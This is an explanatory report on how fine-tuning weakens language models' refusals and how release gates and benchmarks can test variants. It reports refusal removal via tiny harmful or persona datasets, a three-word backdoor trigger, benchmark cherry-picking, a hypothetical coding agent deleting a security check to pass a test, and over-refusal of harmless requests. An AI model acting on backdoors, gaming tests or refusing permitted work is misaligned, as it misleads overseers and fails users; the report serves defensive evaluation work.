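# Safety Evaluation as a Release Condition for Fine-Tuned Language Models

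## What fine-tuning changes and what a release gate does

A large language model's behaviour depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that its maker adjusts during training. Most companies fine-tune an existing model, called the base model, rather than train one from nothing. Fine-tuning means training the base model further on a smaller set of the company's own data, such as support transcripts or contracts, and it produces a variant of the base model. A release gate is a rule that nobody may deploy a variant until it has passed stated tests. The case for including safety tests rests largely on a 2023 finding that fine-tuning can make a model more willing to fulfil harmful requests even when the new data contain nothing harmful.

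### How a model learns to refuse, and how later training alters it

Pretraining, the long first stage, teaches a model only to predict the next token in a very large body of text. After this stage alone, a model answers many harmful requests. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) tested the pretrained Llama-2-7B on 330 harmful instructions, and it gave harmful answers to 68.6% of them. The chat version, which Meta had trained to refuse such requests, gave none. Researchers call models like the chat version "aligned", and the base model a company fine-tunes is usually aligned.

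Makers teach refusal partly by example. In supervised fine-tuning they pair harmful prompts with written refusals and adjust the weights so that those refusals become more probable. A model that saw only refusals would learn to refuse everything, so they mix in harmless prompts with helpful answers. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) writes the quantity to minimise as a weighted sum:

α × (loss on refusals to harmful prompts) + (1 − α) × (loss on answers to harmless prompts)

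A larger α favours safety but may make the model less useful. The familiar symptom is over-refusal, in which the model refuses harmless requests. *Beyond Refusal Patterns* (2026) links it to a high share of refusals in the training data. Preference training usually follows, in which the model learns from judgements about which of several answers is better, either through a reward score (reinforcement learning from human feedback) or directly from pairs of better and worse answers (direct preference optimisation).

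A company that fine-tunes the finished model applies the same training methods to different data. Supervised fine-tuning adjusts the weights to make the company's sample answers as probable as possible, given their prompts. No term in that objective measures refusal, so the training doesn't penalize the model for losing that behavior. Preference training on a company's own rankings has the same gap unless the rankings cover harmful requests.

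In reinforcement fine-tuning with checkable rewards, the model attempts a maths problem or a coding task, a program checks the result, and training makes successful attempts more likely. The objective also subtracts a penalty, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which grows as the variant's output probabilities move away from those of the starting model. *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (Cho, Song and colleagues, 2025) compared variants with their base models on five sets of harmful prompts. Supervised fine-tuning raised the rate of harmful answers by about 25 percentage points on average, while reinforcement fine-tuning lowered it by about 3.

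That second average can hide a decline in safety, because it combines models that started out unsafe and improved with at least one that got worse. On 1,000 prompts from BeaverTails, the rate of harmful responses from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct rose from 9.9% to 15.7% after the team's own reinforcement learning run. A run on Qwen2.5-Math-7B lowered the rate from 62.6% to 38.0%. The supervised fine-tuning side of the comparison includes only two models. The team's proof that safety stays constant assumes that success at the task is statistically independent of safety, which a company would have to check for its own task.

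All these methods can either update every weight or freeze the original weights and train an adapter, a small set of added weights. The usual technique, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), adds the product of two thin matrices to a large weight matrix, which limits the update to a few directions.

### The 2023 experiments

In August 2023, OpenAI let customers fine-tune GPT-3.5 Turbo on their own data. Meta was already giving away the weights of Llama 2 and recommending fine-tuning in its user guide. Two months later, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) reported in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* that fine-tuning could weaken refusals in both models.

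The study's safety benchmark has 330 harmful instructions, 30 for each of 11 kinds of use that Meta and OpenAI prohibit. GPT-4, the judge model, scored each answer from 1 to 5, with 5 the most harmful. The harmfulness rate is the share of answers that scored 5. For each dataset, the study used the same system prompt (standing instructions placed before the user's message) before and after training, so the prompt could not have caused any change in the results.

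| Training data | GPT-3.5 Turbo, before → after | Llama-2-7b-Chat, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful examples | 1.8% → 88.8% | 0.3% → 50.0% |
| 100 harmful examples | 1.8% → 91.8% | 0.3% → 80.0% |
| 10 examples of an "obedient" persona | 0% → 87.3% | 0% → 68.2% |
| Alpaca (everyday instructions) | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |
| Dolly (everyday instructions) | 4.5% → 23.9% | 0.6% → 12.1% |

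The run with ten harmful examples cost less than $0.20 on OpenAI's service. The persona examples contained no toxic language, and OpenAI's moderation tool flagged none of them. The Alpaca and Dolly results are more relevant to a company with honest intentions. Both are public collections of ordinary requests and answers, and a single pass through either, at the officially recommended settings for Llama, weakened refusals. Larger learning rates and smaller batches generally made the damage worse. More passes did not always do so, and the team thought this was probably because an overtrained model becomes worse at answering any question, including harmful ones. In every harmless-data run the team examined, safety suffered more for malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning than for other categories.

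Later work has confirmed the basic result many times. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) reports it in Llama 2 and Mistral models after training on school maths, sentiment labels and code. The most dramatic figures come from *When Safety Routing Breaks* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026), in which training on only 100 Alpaca examples raised the harmful rate of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 6.2% to 75.4%. The training was aggressive, with five passes at 2.5 times the learning rate of the 2023 Alpaca run on Llama, and the model's score on MMLU, a general knowledge test, fell from 68.6% to 55.0%. Extra safety training beforehand did not reliably help. The harmful rate of a version trained on 256 additional safety examples rose from 0% to 85.7%, so a perfect safety score for a base model is weak evidence that its fine-tuned variants are safe.

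Safety drift, the change in measured safety that fine-tuning causes, can run in either direction, which also matters for a release gate. Using LoRA instead of full fine-tuning, Guo and colleagues measured 2.4% after 100 examples, lower than before training, and 44.8% after 5,000. Qwen2.5-7B, trained on the same 5,000 examples with LoRA, reached only 9.1%. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) examined public variants of Llama and Qwen models and found that most had got worse overall, but that this was "not a uniform safety collapse". General capability fell by a little over 9 points in both families, while over-refusal grew by about 20 points on average in the Qwen variants and shrank slightly in the Llama ones. Medical and legal variants provide further evidence.

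### Why harmless data can weaken refusals

In 2023 Qi and colleagues suggested two reasons why fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals. One was catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses an old skill while it learns a new one. The other was a tension between helpfulness and harmlessness, because training only on compliant answers teaches the model to comply. Neither explains why models lose refusal so much faster than other skills.

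Qi and colleagues (2024) offer a fairly concrete reason why a small fine-tuning update can undo refusals. Given 330 harmful instructions, Llama-2-7B-Chat began its answer with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time. When the researchers forced the pretrained model, which had no safety training, to start its answers with similar phrases, its rate of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to between 2% and 16%, depending on the phrase. They also compared the aligned and pretrained models token by token and found most of the difference in the first few tokens of an answer. Fine-tuning on harmful examples affected those same tokens most. If refusal depends mainly on how an answer opens, a small update that changes the opening can undo it.

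Other researchers study the training data. *What Is in Your Safe Data?*, a 2024 paper by Luxi He, Mengzhou Xia and Peter Henderson, searched harmless datasets for the examples that most damage safety. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) summarises those examples as lists, bullet points and mathematical formats. *DataShield* (2026) ranks examples by how far they shift a model's internal state towards compliance. A common explanation for the damage is gradient conflict, in which some examples push the weights in directions that oppose the earlier safety training. When Guo and colleagues tested this by training on the 100 Alpaca examples with the least conflict, the harmful rate still reached 52.7%, compared with 76.2% for 100 random examples.

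Another explanation, which *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) credits to Ji and colleagues, is "elasticity". Pretraining uses far more data than safety training, and on this view further fine-tuning lets the model spring back towards its pretrained behaviour.

*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the most mathematical explanation. Suppose that safety depends on a few directions in a space with billions of dimensions, one for each weight. The paper argues that an update for maths tutoring may start out nearly orthogonal (at right angles) to those directions, which would leave safety unchanged, but that it will not stay orthogonal.

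Near the aligned weights θ₀, a small change Δ costs roughly ½ ΔᵀFΔ in safety. F is the Fisher information matrix, which records how strongly the model's output probabilities react to a small move in each direction. If the step were random, with length η in a space of n dimensions, the expected cost would be η² × trace(F) / 2n, which is tiny when n is in the billions. Fine-tuning steps are not random, however, and the gradient turns as the weights move. After a short training time t,

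θ(t) − θ₀ ≈ −t g + ½ t² (∇g) g

where g is the gradient of the fine-tuning loss at the start and (∇g) g describes how that gradient changes along the path. If g is orthogonal to the safety-relevant directions, the first term does no harm. The second can still point into them. Movement into those directions then grows with t², and because the cost is quadratic in the movement, the loss of safety grows with t⁴. Doubling the training time multiplies the damage by sixteen.

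Springer and colleagues' claim that this degradation is inevitable is stronger than their proof, which covers only the early part of training and holds only if the curvature of the fine-tuning loss bends the path towards the sensitive directions. They did not measure that bending because it takes too much computation for models of this size. On two small models, they found that sensitivity is concentrated in few directions and that the final weight change overlaps more with those directions for most of the more damaging datasets. This overlap score worked reasonably well for full fine-tuning but failed for LoRA. In their own results, the harmfulness score did not rise for two LoRA variants of Llama-3.2-3B, trained on dialogue summaries and school maths. Both scored 1.10 on a scale of 1 to 5, against 1.11 for the original model.

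The low-conflict experiment of Guo and colleagues is consistent with this, since data chosen for a harmless starting direction still broke refusals. When they copied the aligned model's final-layer activity into the damaged one, they recovered 96.9% of the margin by which refusal words outscore compliant ones. Ten safety examples brought the harmful rate back to 0% after the 100-example run. The variant apparently still detects harmful requests, but fine-tuning has disrupted the last step from detection to refusal.

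These accounts overlap more than they conflict. None of them yet lets a company predict from its training data how far a particular variant will drift, so for now the company has to test the variant. The overlap score comes closest to predicting this, but it fails for adapters.

### The parts of a release gate

In 2023, Qi and colleagues recommended using a broad collection of harmful instructions to audit models after fine-tuning, and wrote that "Models failing the safety evaluation shouldn't be released or deployed." A working gate must first specify exactly what is being tested. A production variant is a particular checkpoint (the weights saved at one moment of training), perhaps with an adapter, perhaps compressed, running under a particular system prompt. A score for a neighbouring checkpoint or a different prompt can't stand in for a test of that variant. In the 2023 experiments, the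 unmodified GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate ranged from 1.8% to 5.5% across three system prompts.

The tests have to cover more than harmful requests. *C-ΔΘ* (2026) describes models trained only on about 700 refusal examples. Across 30 combinations of model and harm category, they refused 93% to 100% of harmful prompts, which would pass any test made only of such prompts, but they also refused between 18.6% and 99.2% of harmless ones. The tests should also measure capability, because a model too damaged to answer properly can look safe. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) makes this point in its title. Even a broad set of tests can miss sabotage. Qi and colleagues trained a variant to misbehave only when three chosen words followed the request. Its harmfulness rate was 4.2% on the plain benchmark and 63.3% with the words added.

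Running the same tests on the base model shows how much of a bad score comes from fine-tuning. *Beyond Average Safety* (2026) recommends measuring degradation relative to the starting model, prompt by prompt, because some prompts are difficult for any model. It also shows that the pass rule should not rest on an average, which can hide a large deterioration on a few prompts when many others are easy. A sensible rule caps the variant's harmful compliance rate and limits how much worse than the base model it may be in any one category. The company should set both limits before anyone sees the results.

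Someone must then have the authority to block the release, preferably someone whose launch date does not depend on the decision. The decision record should identify the artefact, the test and judge model versions, both sets of scores, the rule, the decision and who made it. Without those details, nobody can later tell whether the old result still applies to a changed variant.

A hypothetical bank trains an adapter on its customer-service chats. It tests the adapter and base model together, with the same compression and prompt it will use for customers. The tests are 330 general harmful requests, 100 requests for help with fraud, and 200 innocent questions that sound suspicious, such as how to report a stolen card. The bank will release the fine-tuned model only if it complies with at most 5% of the general harmful requests and is no more than 3 percentage points worse than the base model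 on any set. Compliance rises from 2% to 4% on the general set, which is acceptable, but from 3% to 11% on the fraud set, which breaks the 3-point limit. The head of model risk blocks the release and files the scores with the adapter's version number, and the project team goes back to its training data.

### Who can test what

The bank in that example could test everything because it held the weights. A customer that tunes a closed model through its maker's service uploads data, the maker trains the variant on its own machines, and the customer gets back only an address for sending prompts. In the 2023 experiments, the customer controlled only one training setting, the number of passes through the data. The customer can still run any test made of prompts and answers on both the variant and the base model, but it cannot examine the weights or repeat the internal measurements of Springer and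 colleagues. The maker can do both. It can also screen the data, add safety examples, and withhold a variant that fails. OpenAI and Microsoft have built checks of this kind into their services.

A fine-tuned model still needs the final test even after developers screen its training data and add safety examples. OpenAI's public moderation tool flagged only 17 of the 100 harmful instructions that Qi and colleagues used, and a dataset like Alpaca contains nothing to flag. Mixing 1,000 safety examples into Alpaca lowered GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate after fine-tuning from 31.8% to 22.1%, which was still four times the rate before fine-tuning.

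Fine-tuning on a cloud platform involves the platform, the customer and the model's original maker. The platform offers models from several makers, supplies the computers for training and usually hosts the result. Whether the customer may download the weights depends on the model and the contract. Customers need the weights to run every kind of test; without them, they can only send prompts and examine the answers. The platform can test a hosted variant before deciding whether to make it available. The original maker may never see the training data or the variant, even though fine-tuning could weaken its safety training.

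A company that fine-tunes downloaded open weights can run any test it likes on every checkpoint, but no outside party blocks the release of a variant that fails. Qi and colleagues proposed that licences for open models should require variants to pass the model maker's safety checks before release, though they conceded that monitoring and enforcement would be difficult. They also warned that fine-tuning may break the legal link between a harm and the original maker. They advised an education company building a tutoring app for schoolchildren to invest as much in safety as the original maker had, and not to rely on the downloaded model's existing refusals.

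## Medical and legal variants: does the base model's result carry over?

For medical and legal models, a good safety score before fine-tuning doesn't reliably predict a good score afterwards. Some variants become safer than their base model and others less safe, and for many of them the direction of the change depends on the benchmark. A hospital or law firm that adopts a specialised model will often find a published safety report for the base model but none for the variant, and it can't rely on the base model's report to judge the variant.

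### One variant, two verdicts

Khan, Winecoff and colleagues (2026) examined 100 models in *Safety Drift After Fine-Tuning*. Some were widely used medical and legal variants, and others were controlled adaptations of open models, tested alongside their base models. The fine-tuning was benign, meaning it was intended to improve the model at a task, not to weaken its safety. The team ran both general-purpose and domain-specific safety benchmarks. Measured safety changed a lot, and models frequently improved on some benchmarks while getting worse on others.

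Even after testing its variant, a company may not know whether fine-tuning made it more or less safe. Suppose it tests a legal variant on a general benchmark of requests for malware and fraud schemes, and on a legal benchmark of requests for help with things like hiding documents from a court. The base model complies with 10% of the general requests and 20% of the legal ones. After training on thousands of legal exchanges, the variant complies with 6% and 35%, perhaps because it has become more likely to answer anything that looks like legal work. A tester using only one benchmark would accurately report either a 4-point improvement or a 15-point decline, depending on the benchmark. The average of the two rates rises from 15% to 20.5%, which hides that they moved in opposite directions.

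Benchmarks that all measure refusal can disagree too. *SafeTune* (2026), which presents a toolkit for auditing and repairing variants, found that the conclusion about a medical version of Llama-3.1-8B could flip depending on which of seven such benchmarks was used. A developer could therefore cheat by choosing a benchmark after seeing the scores, since there is often one on which the variant improved. A release rule needs to name its benchmarks beforehand, and at least one of them should resemble the work the variant will do.

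Khan and colleagues conclude that governance built around base-model evaluations can't manage the risks of fine-tuned models. They call for explicit re-evaluation of these models in contexts relevant to their deployment. The need for re-evaluation follows directly from their results. The context matters just as much, because if benchmarks disagree about whether fine-tuning made a model more or less safe, a company that retests its variant only on a general benchmark may be falsely reassured.

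The Center for Democracy and Technology, a US technology policy nonprofit, described the research in *Out of Tune*. According to tianpan.co's *The Fine-Tune That Erased the Alignment You Inherited* (2026), the Center warns that drift shows up in long, task-specific conversations, which single-question benchmarks don't test. This warning comes secondhand from a software blog, so it deserves less weight than the disagreement between benchmarks. It is still plausible, because a legal assistant's users rarely stop after one question.

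### The same specialty, opposite results

Nakao and Takemoto (2026), in *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control*, put 72 language models in charge of a simulated robot in a patient's room. The prompt described three patients, a nurse, a visitor and the medical equipment, and listed 11 skills the robot could perform. Each model received 270 harmful instructions, one per session, such as to ignore an emergency alarm or to give one patient another patient's medication. The model could refuse or reply with a command in JSON, a structured text format that software can read. A mock server confirmed each command so the model could continue to the next step.

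The judge model, GPT-5.4, compared each response with the American Medical Association's principles of medical ethics. The study's main measure, the violation rate, is the share of responses in which the judge found at least one breach. It averaged 54.4% across the 72 models and ranged from 6.3% to 98.1%.

The researchers paired each of the 14 medical models with a general-purpose counterpart. Seven of the medical models had a lower violation rate than their counterparts. Across all 14 pairs, the medical model's rate was 3.4 percentage points lower on average, a difference that chance alone could easily produce (p = 0.451).

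Medical training did change violation rates, but the increases and decreases largely cancel out in the average. The UltraMedical models consistently had lower violation rates than their counterparts, while Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and the Aloe models had higher ones. MedGemma, Google's medical version of Gemma 3, had a higher rate than its counterpart at 4 billion parameters and a lower one at 27 billion.

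Developers built both UltraMedical and OpenBioLLM on Llama 3, and both UltraMedical and Meditron3 on Llama 3.1. Even a hospital that knew everything about the safety of Llama 3, and knew that a variant was medical, could not have predicted whether that variant would be more or less safe than its base model.

A base model can be safer than others and still have a high violation rate. The median rate in the study was 72.8% for open-weight models and 23.7% for proprietary ones, and all 17 Llama models exceeded 60%. Hospitals often can't send patient data to an outside company, which gives them a practical reason to run open-weight models on their own machines, so they are likely to start from the less safe group. Larger and newer open-weight models did better, so a hospital can use base model scores to help choose which model to fine-tune, but it can't rely on them to decide whether to release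 the fine-tuned model.

Adding safety reminders to the prompt also made one medical model refuse almost every harmless instruction. Nakao and Takemoto tested reminders to behave responsibly on the 17 models with violation rates above 80%, and the average rate fell from 90.1% to 84.6%. To check that models weren't just refusing everything, they had also rewritten all 270 instructions into harmless ones. The 4-billion-parameter MedGemma refused 7.0% of these without the reminder and 96.3% with it. That would make a robot useless on a ward, and testing the other 16 models would not have revealed the problem.

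Deliberate safety training can make medical models safer. *MedSafetyBench* (2024) found that public medical models, including Meditron-70b and Med42-70b, fell short of medical safety standards, and that fine-tuning on the benchmark's safety examples improved them. Nakao and Takemoto suggest, based on UltraMedical, that medical fine-tuning can preserve safety if developers design it to. That may be right, but their study compares finished models, so it can't identify which part of UltraMedical's training helped.

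### Which comparisons isolate fine-tuning

A safety gap between two published models can have several causes. The developer of a medical variant may have changed the data, training method and chat format together. The developer may also have started from the pretrained model, while the comparison uses the chat version. In that case the variant never had the chat version's refusals to lose. A buyer can still use the comparison to choose the safer model, but it is much weaker evidence that fine-tuning caused the gap.

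An early commercial test has this problem. Robust Intelligence, an AI security company, first published it in a 2024 press release, *Fine-Tuning Breaks Model Alignment and Introduces New Vulnerabilities*, and it later appeared on the blog of the network equipment maker Cisco. According to Cisco's *Fine-Tuning LLMs Breaks Their Safety and Security Alignment*, the team sent 250 jailbreak prompts, written to get around a model's refusals, to Llama-2-7B and to three variants that Microsoft researchers had published for biomedicine, finance and law.

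The team rated the harmfulness of responses from 0 to 4. Llama-2-7B scored above 1 on 1.6% of its responses, and the three variants did so on 26.4%, 26.8% and 27.6%. All four models understood the prompts about equally well, so better comprehension doesn't explain the gap. The announcement that variants were "over 22 times more likely" to respond harmfully overstates the difference, because that figure is a ratio of odds. The percentages differ by a factor of about 17.

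Cisco sells AI security products and its post ends by recommending one, which is a reason to check the work. The post quotes the Microsoft researchers as saying that they continued to train "LLaMA-7B", the name of an earlier model than the Llama-2-7B used as the control, so it is unclear whether the test compared the variants with the model they were trained from. The result fits with later findings, but on its own it can't show how much safety the domain training removed.

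*Safety Direction Adapter* found that most of its public variants had become less safe, and it matched them to the correct base models. But it chose the variants by reviewing model cards, the descriptions that developers publish with their models, and deliberately included some whose makers had removed refusals. It kept nine models from one Llama lineage and five from one Qwen lineage. The paper acknowledges that this isn't a random sample, so a company can't use its averages to predict how a typical download will behave. Khan and colleagues' sample is stronger because it combines deployed models, which show what happens in practice, with controlled adaptations, which give evidence about the cause.

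To isolate the effect of fine-tuning, researchers have to fine-tune models themselves and change one thing at a time. Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*, wrote 1,000 harmless English training examples with the help of a Google model and translated them into eight other languages. They fine-tuned six small models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families on each of the nine versions. They trained each combination with three random seeds, which set the chance elements of training, for both one and three passes through the data. With the six original models and 27 extra runs at other settings, this made 357 models.

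The safety test was SORRY-Bench, which has 440 harmful prompts on 44 topics. The team tested each variant in English and in the language of its training data, and native speakers checked the translated prompts. The table gives the share of harmful prompts that the smallest models fulfilled before and after one pass.

| Model and training language | English test | Test in the training language |
|---|---|---|
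| Gemma-3-1B, Portuguese | 30.2% → 72.0% | 17.7% → 60.3% |
| Gemma-3-1B, Hindi | 30.2% → 76.8% | 16.6% → 42.0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, Portuguese | 34.5% → 49.5% | 13.2% → 25.8% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, Hindi | 34.5% → 50.5% | 23.0% → 13.7% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, Portuguese | 83.2% → 72.5% | 65.7% → 43.0% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, Hindi | 83.2% → 36.5% | 42.3% → 4.8% |

The Llama model trained in Hindi became less safe in English and safer in Hindi. Khan and colleagues found the same kind of disagreement between benchmarks, but here it appeared when the same prompts were used in two languages. The Qwen model appeared to become safer, but it also became less willing to fulfil harmless requests, and the researchers suspect that training damaged it rather than making it safer.

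The larger Gemma-3-4B is the most awkward case for a release gate. Training it on the English examples hardly changed its compliance with harmful prompts on the English test, and training it on other languages generally lowered that compliance. But the Portuguese variant fulfilled four times as many harmful prompts as the original model when both were tested in Portuguese. A company preparing an assistant for Brazil could run the standard English benchmark, find no problem, and release it. Across the study, testing in the training language showed a larger rise in compliance than the all-English comparison in two thirds of cases.

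The team found no convenient substitute for a safety test. Changes in general knowledge scores did not consistently track changes in compliance, so a variant that still does well on an exam may have stopped refusing harmful requests. The team also measured how far fine-tuning had moved the models' internal representation of harmful prompts. English training moved it furthest in five of the six models, but the English variants often stayed closest to the original rate of compliance, so a small internal change did not guarantee a small change in behaviour.

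This design supports a causal claim much better than a comparison of published models does, because the base model, the training recipe and the meaning of the examples stayed nearly the same. The exception is Irish. Reviewers who checked a sample of the training data judged 17% of the Irish translations inaccurate, compared with at most 2% in any other language. The recipe also used an unusually strong setting for the adapters. At a quarter of that strength, the Portuguese version of Gemma-3-1B fulfilled 36.8% of harmful prompts on the English test instead of 72.0%, so a company shouldn't expect drift of the same size from its own settings. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* found that even trivial changes to a training setup can alter the safety result. The models had at most 4 billion parameters, and the larger ones generally changed less, though the fourfold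 rise in Portuguese came from one of the larger ones.

Three of the same researchers had seen a similar effect on a different measure in *The effect of fine-tuning on language model toxicity* (2024). A small amount of LoRA fine-tuning on harmless data could significantly change how much toxic text Gemma, Llama and Phi models produced, even though their developers had trained them to produce less of it.

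The content of ordinary business data also matters. Choudhari and Singh, in *The Hidden Costs of Domain Fine-Tuning*, fine-tuned open chat models of up to 8 billion parameters on 5,000 real message pairs from a booking service's customer support. They trained each model once with customers' personal data removed, once with it included, and once with it included but the speakers' roles swapped. On SORRY-Bench, the average share of strong refusals fell from 42.6% in the base models to single digits after fine-tuning. It fell the most in models trained on personal data, which also gave harmful answers that leaked personal data in a double-digit percentage of cases.

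Because the same messages appear with and without personal data, comparing the two versions gives some evidence of that data's effect. The researchers argue that companies should remove personal data for safety as well as privacy, although fine-tuning on the cleaned version also weakened refusals. Swapping the roles reduced leaks somewhat but didn't reliably restore refusals. Harmful answers may have risen by less than strong refusals fell, because some of the remaining replies may be weak refusals or irrelevant. When the researchers asked philosophical questions, the variants often returned to bookings, and those trained on personal data sometimes leaked customers' identifiers in these replies too.

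### Variants that act through tools

SORRY-Bench scores the text of a reply and counts a refusal as safe. This works badly for an agent, a model that acts through tools such as a code runner, a database or a robot arm. An agent can do damage over several steps while carrying out a request that nobody would want it to refuse.

A bank's developer might ask a coding agent to make a failing test pass. The agent could fix the fault, but it could also delete the security check that caused the failure or copy a password into the code. If the bank fine-tuned the agent on its own code, and its engineers often took such shortcuts, the variant may learn to prefer them, even if it still refuses every request for malware in a standard benchmark.

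*Safety Drift in Human-Centered Coding Agents*, a 2026 paper, argues that developers typically certify coding agents once, at release, and then keep adapting them by tuning them to a code repository, adding adapters, training them on the organisation's preferences and changing the rules for their tools. The paper's central distinction is between suppression and representation shaping. Suppression blocks unsafe behaviour at the surface, for example by teaching the model to refuse certain requests, and a small later update may bring the behaviour back. Representation shaping aims to change the model's internal tendencies so that it stays safe through a range of ordinary updates.

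The paper proposes that developers measure safety, usefulness, tool use and how easily a person can verify the agent's work before and after each adaptation, then report how much safe behaviour remains in each category. It doesn't establish how often adapted coding agents go wrong, but it does identify a gap in any release check that runs only when the weights change. An agent given permission to write to a live database can do more harm than before, even though its refusal score hasn't changed.

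In the robot experiment, Nakao and Takemoto judged the commands that models issued as well as their words. Models were better at refusing to steal supplies or smash equipment than at refusing to delay an emergency response or tamper with a medical device. Their explanation is that theft and destruction are obvious from the wording, while a harmful change to a ventilator's settings can look like a normal clinical order. A benchmark full of openly malicious requests would miss much of this less obvious harm.

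They also point to earlier research in which models that refused in conversation were more likely to comply when they had to produce structured commands. If that holds for medical variants, a free-text test will underestimate the danger of connecting one to a robot. Their experiment used only structured commands, so it can't measure the size of that underestimate. A company can test its own agent by giving the variant and the base model the same tasks in a sandbox, with copies of the real tools, and comparing what each does.

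### From test scores to harm

None of these experiments measured injuries to patients or losses to clients. Nakao and Takemoto's robot existed only in simulation, and they assumed it would carry out every valid command correctly. They relied on a single judge model, checked 45 of its judgements by hand, and used models from the same GPT family to write most of the instructions. They warn against treating even the best-scoring models as safe for unsupervised work with patients. A low violation rate in a simulation is weak evidence of safety, and violation rates don't measure how often a real nurse would give such an order.

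Compliance on SORRY-Bench likewise doesn't directly measure real-world harm. The harm done by a less safe variant depends on how often its users make dangerous requests, whether the answers give them anything they couldn't easily find elsewhere, and what other safeguards the company has in place. A Portuguese tutoring app, for example, may never receive most of the benchmark's 440 prompts. Khan and colleagues argue that relying on base-model tests overlooks practical sources of harm, particularly in high-stakes fields. This is a reasonable inference from unstable scores, but the scores alone don't demonstrate it.

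The leaks in the booking experiment come closest to actual harm, because a deployed assistant that shows one customer's identifier to another has already breached that customer's privacy. Medical and legal advice leads to harm less directly, and tracing that harm would require incident reports that record which variant was running and how its scores differed from its base model's. Until companies keep such records, they can use drift to decide which variants to hold back and examine, but not to estimate how many people a release would hurt.

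## 150 checkpoints in Canada: can the test be repeated?

Comparing a variant's safety score with its base model's, as a release gate does, is only meaningful if both scores would be about the same when measured again. Kathleen Fraser and three colleagues at Canada's National Research Council wanted to study ways of protecting fine-tuned models, but found that they first had to check how consistent the measurements were. For *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, they produced 150 checkpoints from two small open models. In the most extreme case, two runs that differed only in their random seed produced models that fulfilled 73% and 82% of harmful requests.

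### Five runs of one recipe

The team trained Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B-v0.3 on 14,624 question-and-answer pairs from Dolly and, separately, on the same number from Alpaca. Both sets excluded safety-related questions. The team used LoRA adapters, saved a checkpoint after each of five passes through the data, and ran each combination of model and dataset with five seeds, for a total of 100 checkpoints. The other 50 come from an experiment in which the team trained Llama on its own answers.

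Every checkpoint then answered the 440 SORRY-Bench prompts. The benchmark's own judge, a small Mistral model trained on 2,640 human-labelled answers, graded the responses. Its agreement with human labels was 0.81 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

Some of the variation appeared without any retraining. The temperature setting controls how much chance enters the choice of each token. At 0 the model always picks the most probable token, and at 0.7 it may answer the same prompt differently each time. One Llama variant, asked twice for an insult aimed at Asian students, scolded the user the first time and wrote xenophobic abuse the second. When the researchers ran the benchmark five times on a single checkpoint at 0.7, scores generally varied more for fine-tuned models than for the original ones.

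Changing the seed added to this. The gap between 73% and 82%, from Llama after four passes through Dolly, was the widest among 20 combinations of model, dataset and number of passes. Part of it is probably noise in the benchmark. Even if five models had the same true rate, and each faced a fresh set of 440 prompts, the highest score would be about 5 points above the lowest on average. The size of the increase varied, but compliance rose substantially in every combination, whatever the seed.

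Raising the temperature from 0 to 0.7 increased the Llama variants' average compliance and made no visible difference to Mistral's. The Llama ranges overlapped so much that a team using only one seed could have concluded that the higher temperature reduced compliance.

The judge can also count a request as fulfilled when the answer isn't harmful. When asked for insults to use on a relative, one Llama variant gave a rambling answer about the economy and a Mistral variant listed obscenities. The judge counted the request as fulfilled in both cases, but a separate toxicity scorer gave the Llama answer 0.04 out of 1 and the Mistral answer 0.90.

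The group repeated part of the work on GPT-4o-mini through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. The fine-tuned variants were safer on average than the original model, but the researchers think OpenAI was adding its own safety measures, so this result doesn't isolate the effect of the training data. Partway through, OpenAI flagged their account for political campaigning, almost certainly because of ten benchmark prompts on political persuasion, and they finished the experiment without those prompts. A company that tests a hosted model should clear its harmful prompts with the provider first.

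### Were the starting models trained to refuse?

The paper describes both starting models as instruction-tuned, but its footnotes link to the pretrained versions, which are different models. The demonstration in Mistral AI's *Model Card for Mistral-7B-v0.3* prompts the model with "This is a test", and the model continues with an emergency broadcast announcement, as a text predictor would. The Instruct version is a separate model made from that one, according to NVIDIA's *mistralai / mistral-7b-instruct-v0.3*, and Mistral AI warns that even the Instruct version has no moderation mechanisms. NVIDIA also lists Llama-3.2-1B and Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct separately. Only the tuned Llama versions were trained for helpfulness and safety, according to the copy of Meta's model card hosted by Replicate.

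If the footnotes are right, the models rarely refused requests before fine-tuning, so the experiment didn't measure the loss of refusals. A pretrained model often fails to fulfil a harmful request because its output drifts off topic. Fine-tuning on Dolly or Alpaca teaches it to answer questions, including harmful ones, and that alone would increase compliance.

The same doubt affects the experiment with Llama's own answers. The researchers kept the Dolly and Alpaca questions but trained Llama on answers it had written itself. Compliance ended up only slightly above the starting level, and far below the level after training on the original answers. They concluded that compliance rises because of content new to the model, not because of the mechanics of LoRA and compression. That is a good inference if the model began with safety training, but if it didn't, its own answers may have been too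 aimless to teach it how to answer anything.

The case that fine-tuning weakens refusals rests on many other studies and doesn't depend on this one. The findings on repeatability also hold, because the seeds and temperatures changed the scores regardless of what the models had learned before. It is less clear that a safety-trained model's scores would vary as much.

### Incoherent answers and a capability goal

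In June 2026 three of the same researchers, with Krishnapriya Vishnubhotla as lead author, published *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*. This time they stated that they started with instruction-tuned chat models, two from the Llama family and two from Qwen. They trained each on five datasets with four adapter settings and tested it after each of five passes. The safety test used 1,840 harmful prompts from four collections. Llama Guard 3 classified each answer as harmful or not, and for some comparisons the SORRY-Bench judge classified whether the answer complied with the prompt.

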